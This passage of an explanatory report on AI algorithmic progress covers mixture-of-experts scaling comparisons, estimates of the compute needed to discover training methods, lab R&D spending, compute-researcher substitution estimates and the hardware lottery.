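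Some of the disagreement comes from what each study held fixed. Aidan Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that dense models would overtake mixtures of experts at very large sizes, but they trained every model on 130 billion tokens. Krajewski and colleagues argue that mixture-of-experts models need more text as they grow to show their advantage, and that the gap widens if each design gets its optimal amount. Fits by Tian and colleagues suggest that at 10²² FLOP the best mixture-of-experts model should train on about 1.8 times as much text as the best dense one. As with Chinchilla's recipe, part of the gain depends on having more data.

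The studies also treat memory differently. Tian's model stores almost three times as many parameters as its dense rival, and the comparison does not adjust for this. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, set a harder test by giving both designs the same total number of parameters, compute and data. A mixture of experts can still outperform a dense model if it activates a suitable share of its experts, but its advantage is smaller than when it is allowed more memory. It also needs more training tokens, which the group supplies by reusing text.

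It is unclear whether the gain grows. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the scaling law's constants, not its exponents, which would make the gain roughly constant. Even Krajewski's estimate, in which the gain doubles from 20 to 40 between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ FLOP, implies slow growth. If training compute grew fourfold a year, that doubling would take about eight years, a growth rate of roughly 9% a year. This would make the baseline example less stark, since the gain over dense Transformers would no longer be flat, but it is far below 63%.

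### Progress at constant compute

If the largest gains depend on scale, past progress is a poor guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains why estimates based on past progress could be too high or too low.

If the future resembles the past, freezing compute would slow algorithmic progress. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency rose by a factor of 21,400 from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen by a factor of 155 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months, compared with every 13 months at fixed compute. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer itself, so progress after its arrival would have been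 much slower still.

According to the other argument, progress at a fixed budget could become faster than it has been. If different ideas become useful at different scales, small training runs are a poor guide to how many ideas remain to be found at larger ones. Researchers who stopped scaling at 10³² FLOP might find many methods that would have looked useless at 10²⁷. Forethought considers this plausible but offers mostly general reasons, such as that organizing 10,000 people well brings greater gains than organizing ten. No one has measured either effect at current budgets, because the experiments with a known baseline used far less compute.

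## How much compute it took to find the ideas

Finding a method takes compute beyond that used in the final training run, including compute for trial runs, comparisons with older methods and failed attempts.

### Thirty-six innovations behind two language models

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into developing 36 methods that Meta and DeepSeek used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including methods inherited from these models' predecessors. For each method, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimated the total compute its inventors used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it, including the ablations. Barnett also recorded the hardware capacity they used, where the papers reported it.

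Finding the Transformer took a total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The machine would need five and a half days to do this much at its full rated speed, so in practice it probably took a few weeks.

| Method | Year | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware capacity (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into common word pieces | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
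| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's parameters, gradients and optimizer averages among many chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla's scaling law | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

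Barnett's 36 estimates add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 40% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and 4% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Multi-token prediction alone accounts for a quarter of the total. The Transformer accounts for less than 0.003%, yet Gundlach estimates that it brought most of the efficiency gain since the LSTM, so the compute used to find a method is a poor guide to its value.

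Nine of the 36 advances took negligible compute to find. Most of these are ways of doing the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors could test them with a few training steps instead of training a whole model. Even these short tests could need a lot of hardware. One method for splitting a large model over many GPUs was tested briefly on chips with the combined capacity of about 480 H100s.

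The compute that inventors used for the other 27 methods grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.9 to 3.4. Hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold a year, but operations per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, so inventors were also spending more. The largest training runs grew a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, or about 4.6-fold a year, so the published experiments became smaller relative to them.

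Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have found under a limit on compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100 GPUs. The two caps affect different methods. ZeRO, for example, fits under the first cap but not the second. The hardware result is less certain, because Barnett found the hardware capacity for only 23 of the 36 methods, and the missing ones include most of the methods that used the most compute. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama, eight H100s would need almost two years to repeat the experiments behind latent attention.

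### FlashAttention, an exact rearrangement

Tri Dao and colleagues introduced FlashAttention in 2022. It makes attention faster without changing its result, so testing such methods can take little compute.

Attention gives each token a weighted average of the values of other tokens. For a text of 8,000 tokens, the weights form a table with 64 million entries per head. A GPU has a large, slow memory and a much smaller, faster one beside its arithmetic units. Ordinary software wrote the whole table to the slow memory and read it back, so the arithmetic units were idle much of the time. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in the fast memory, keeping running totals so that it never stores the whole table.

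Suppose that a token gives four others the unscaled weights 1, 3, 2 and 2, and that their values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. Computed all at once, the average is

(1×10 + 3×20 + 2×30 + 2×40) / (1 + 3 + 2 + 2) = 210/8 = 26.25.

When the calculation is split into two blocks, the first pair of tokens gives the totals 70 and 4, and the second pair gives 140 and 4. These add up to 210 and 8, which give the same average as the unsplit calculation. Sparse attention, by contrast, skips most of the comparisons between tokens, so DeepSeek had to train a model to find out whether the model's quality suffered.

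Showing that FlashAttention is correct and fast only required comparing outputs and measuring time. Models were also trained with it, which is why Barnett's figure for it is 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and it isn't among the nine methods that took the least compute. GPUs already had the fast and slow memory it uses when the Transformer appeared in 2017, so FlashAttention could probably have been invented up to five years earlier.

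### What published experiments leave out

Barnett describes the estimates as a lower bound on the compute researchers used. Papers seldom report failed experiments. Other groups often test a method later at larger scale, which can take far more compute than the first paper did. Every paper also builds on earlier work that the estimate doesn't count. The list leaves out discoveries that companies such as OpenAI and Google kept secret.

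However, the same discoveries might have been possible with less compute than these estimates. Researchers with fewer chips would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. Barnett adds that scarcity might have led them to different methods better suited to small compute budgets.

Ilya Sutskever, one of the three inventors of AlexNet, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that research needs some compute, but that it is "far from obvious" that it needs the largest amount ever. He pointed out that AlexNet needed two GPUs, and that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he equated with about two of today's. Barnett's figure is lower still, at less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Sutskever accepted that more compute helps a company build the best system, especially when its rivals all use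 the same approach.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that the Transformer became famous only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a company with 50 ideas could tell which was the next Transformer. Sutskever replied that someone doing something different does not need the largest scale to prove it. He has a stake in this answer because he runs Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had raised $3 billion, less than Patel thought OpenAI spent on experiments in a year.

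Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described the problem Patel raised. Epoch AI's newsletter quotes him as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas look bad at small scale but good at large scale. Training on human ratings and training a model to reason at length, for example, would probably have done little for a model the size of GPT-2. Either way, a small experiment gives a misleading result that only a larger one can correct. Eight GPUs were enough for the Transformer's inventors to show that it translated better than its rivals, but not that its lead would keep growing.

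### How laboratories divide their compute

According to press reports, OpenAI told investors that it would spend $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on running its models for users, and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full research cost for 2024 at $2 billion. It added the $3 billion for training, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training, and estimated a total of $5 billion for research and development.

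Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released over roughly the following year cost only about $500 million. GPT-4.5 is the largest and most uncertain item. Epoch AI assumed that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, which gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so the conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere holds across this range. It does depend on the press reports, which included projections for the last months of 2024.

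Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. A company that follows others might need fewer experiments because it can learn from them what works. MiniMax's share fits this but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

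The rest of the money paid for generating training data and training models that the companies never released, as well as for the search for ideas. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

Even so, these budgets are far larger than the cost of the published experiments. At Meta's speed, Barnett's total of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.2 million H100 hours, or $2.4 million at $2 an hour. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research and development in 2024, excluding final training runs. If only 1% of that went to finding better pretraining methods, it would be almost twenty times the cost of all the experiments Barnett counted. Failed trials and tests at scale probably explain much of the difference, but nobody has published figures that show how much.

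OpenAI's cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the share of OpenAI's compute that went to research and training at about half in 2025, down from the year before.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Large budgets show that laboratories choose to run many experiments, but the laboratories might have found the same methods with fewer experiments and more thought. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to try to measure how far thought can replace experiments. They wanted to know whether AI systems doing researchers' work could speed up progress without more chips, but the same measurement also shows how far the discovery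 of ideas depends on compute.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how a laboratory reacts when the price of one input changes relative to the other:

compute per researcher ∝ (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ.

Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is 1, the laboratory doubles its compute per researcher. If σ is 2.58, it uses six times as much per researcher, which suggests that compute and researchers can easily replace each other. If σ is 0, compute per researcher stays the same, because each researcher needs a fixed amount. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

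Whitfill and Wu measured research compute both by counting operations and by counting how many experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest models. A laboratory whose research compute is a third of its training compute can run 333 experiments that each use a thousandth of its latest model's training compute. If its next model takes ten times as much compute and its research compute stays the same, it can run only 33 experiments at a thousandth of the new model's compute.

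| Data used | σ, counting operations | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations, 2014–2024 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Since 2020 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with another way of calculating the price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Compute and researchers are close substitutes by the first measure but almost perfect complements by the second, in which case doubling the number of researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but most of the estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which measure is right. They describe the results as similar in every test, although the 0.89 in the last row is just below 1, the dividing line between complements and substitutes.

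The second result deserves less weight than the first. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments a laboratory can run constant for every company and year. The second formula also includes training compute as an explanatory variable, so in effect it uses training compute to explain a third of training compute. Its very close fit to the data is therefore no surprise. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time. The assumed ratio may also be too low, since Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI counted as training in 2024 was not used for final training runs.

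The disagreement is about whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this as unclear, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute as a possible bottleneck. Barnett's data offer some evidence that experiments need not grow in proportion, because compute in published experiments grew more slowly than compute in the largest runs. But the data leave out the most expensive tests, which happen inside companies that don't publish them.

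### The hardware lottery

Chip design can also affect which ideas succeed. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argues that a research idea can win because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. She calls this a hardware lottery.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Until the 2000s, most researchers used ordinary processors (CPUs), which carry out a few instructions at a time and fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. Neural networks consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which overload that channel. GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once, suit this work much better. Hooker notes that a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and that another team did the same task a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

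Software mattered too. Into the 1990s, AI researchers mainly used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suit logical rules but are awkward for neural networks. Hooker thinks this helps explain the long popularity of rule-based AI.

The hardware lottery complicates any claim that an advance needed no new hardware. The Transformer ran on existing GPUs, but its speed advantage over the LSTM depends on them, and Muon relies on the matrix multiplication that GPUs do best. The chips' designers therefore deserve part of the credit for the successful methods, even if they did their work years earlier and for another purpose.

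Ideas that lost the lottery are harder to name. Hooker's best candidate is the capsule network, a 2017 image-recognition design meant to track how the parts of an object fit together. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are optimized for matrix multiplication. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would beat ordinary ones on suitable chips, and Hooker acknowledges that such questions are hard to answer.

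### Ideas that waited for decades

Hooker dates backpropagation, the backward calculation of the gradient, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks go back to 1982, and researchers first trained them with backpropagation in 1989. Neural networks of this kind became widely accepted only about three decades later, a delay Hooker attributes largely to hardware.

The 1989 digit recognizer and AlexNet allow a rough test of this. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, counted the same way as for the 152-layer residual network.

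| Machine | Operations per second | Digit recognizer | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 workstation | 2 × 10⁵ | 3 days | About 80,000 years |
| Good desktop computer, early 2000s | 10⁹ | 1 minute | 16 years |
| Two GPUs at 10¹² each | 2 × 10¹² | Under a second | 3 days |

No refinement known today would have closed a gap of 80,000 years, since even the 44-fold reduction that EfficientNet later achieved would leave about 1,800. Large convolutional networks had to wait for faster machines, although small ones like LeCun's already worked in 1989. Sutskever said on the podcast that, as a result, researchers in the 1990s with good ideas could give only very small demonstrations, which convinced no one.

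Hardware doesn't explain the whole delay, though. Hooker cites researchers who were already using GPUs for neural networks in 2004 and 2006, six to eight years before AlexNet. Others still had to write software for the chips, and AlexNet also needed ImageNet, which did not yet exist. The repeated invention of backpropagation also suggests that published ideas can get lost, and faster computers won't help until someone finds them again.

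Hardware explains much less of the delay for batch normalization, residual connections and diffusion on small images than for convolutional networks. People already had convolutional networks but needed faster machines to show what they could do.
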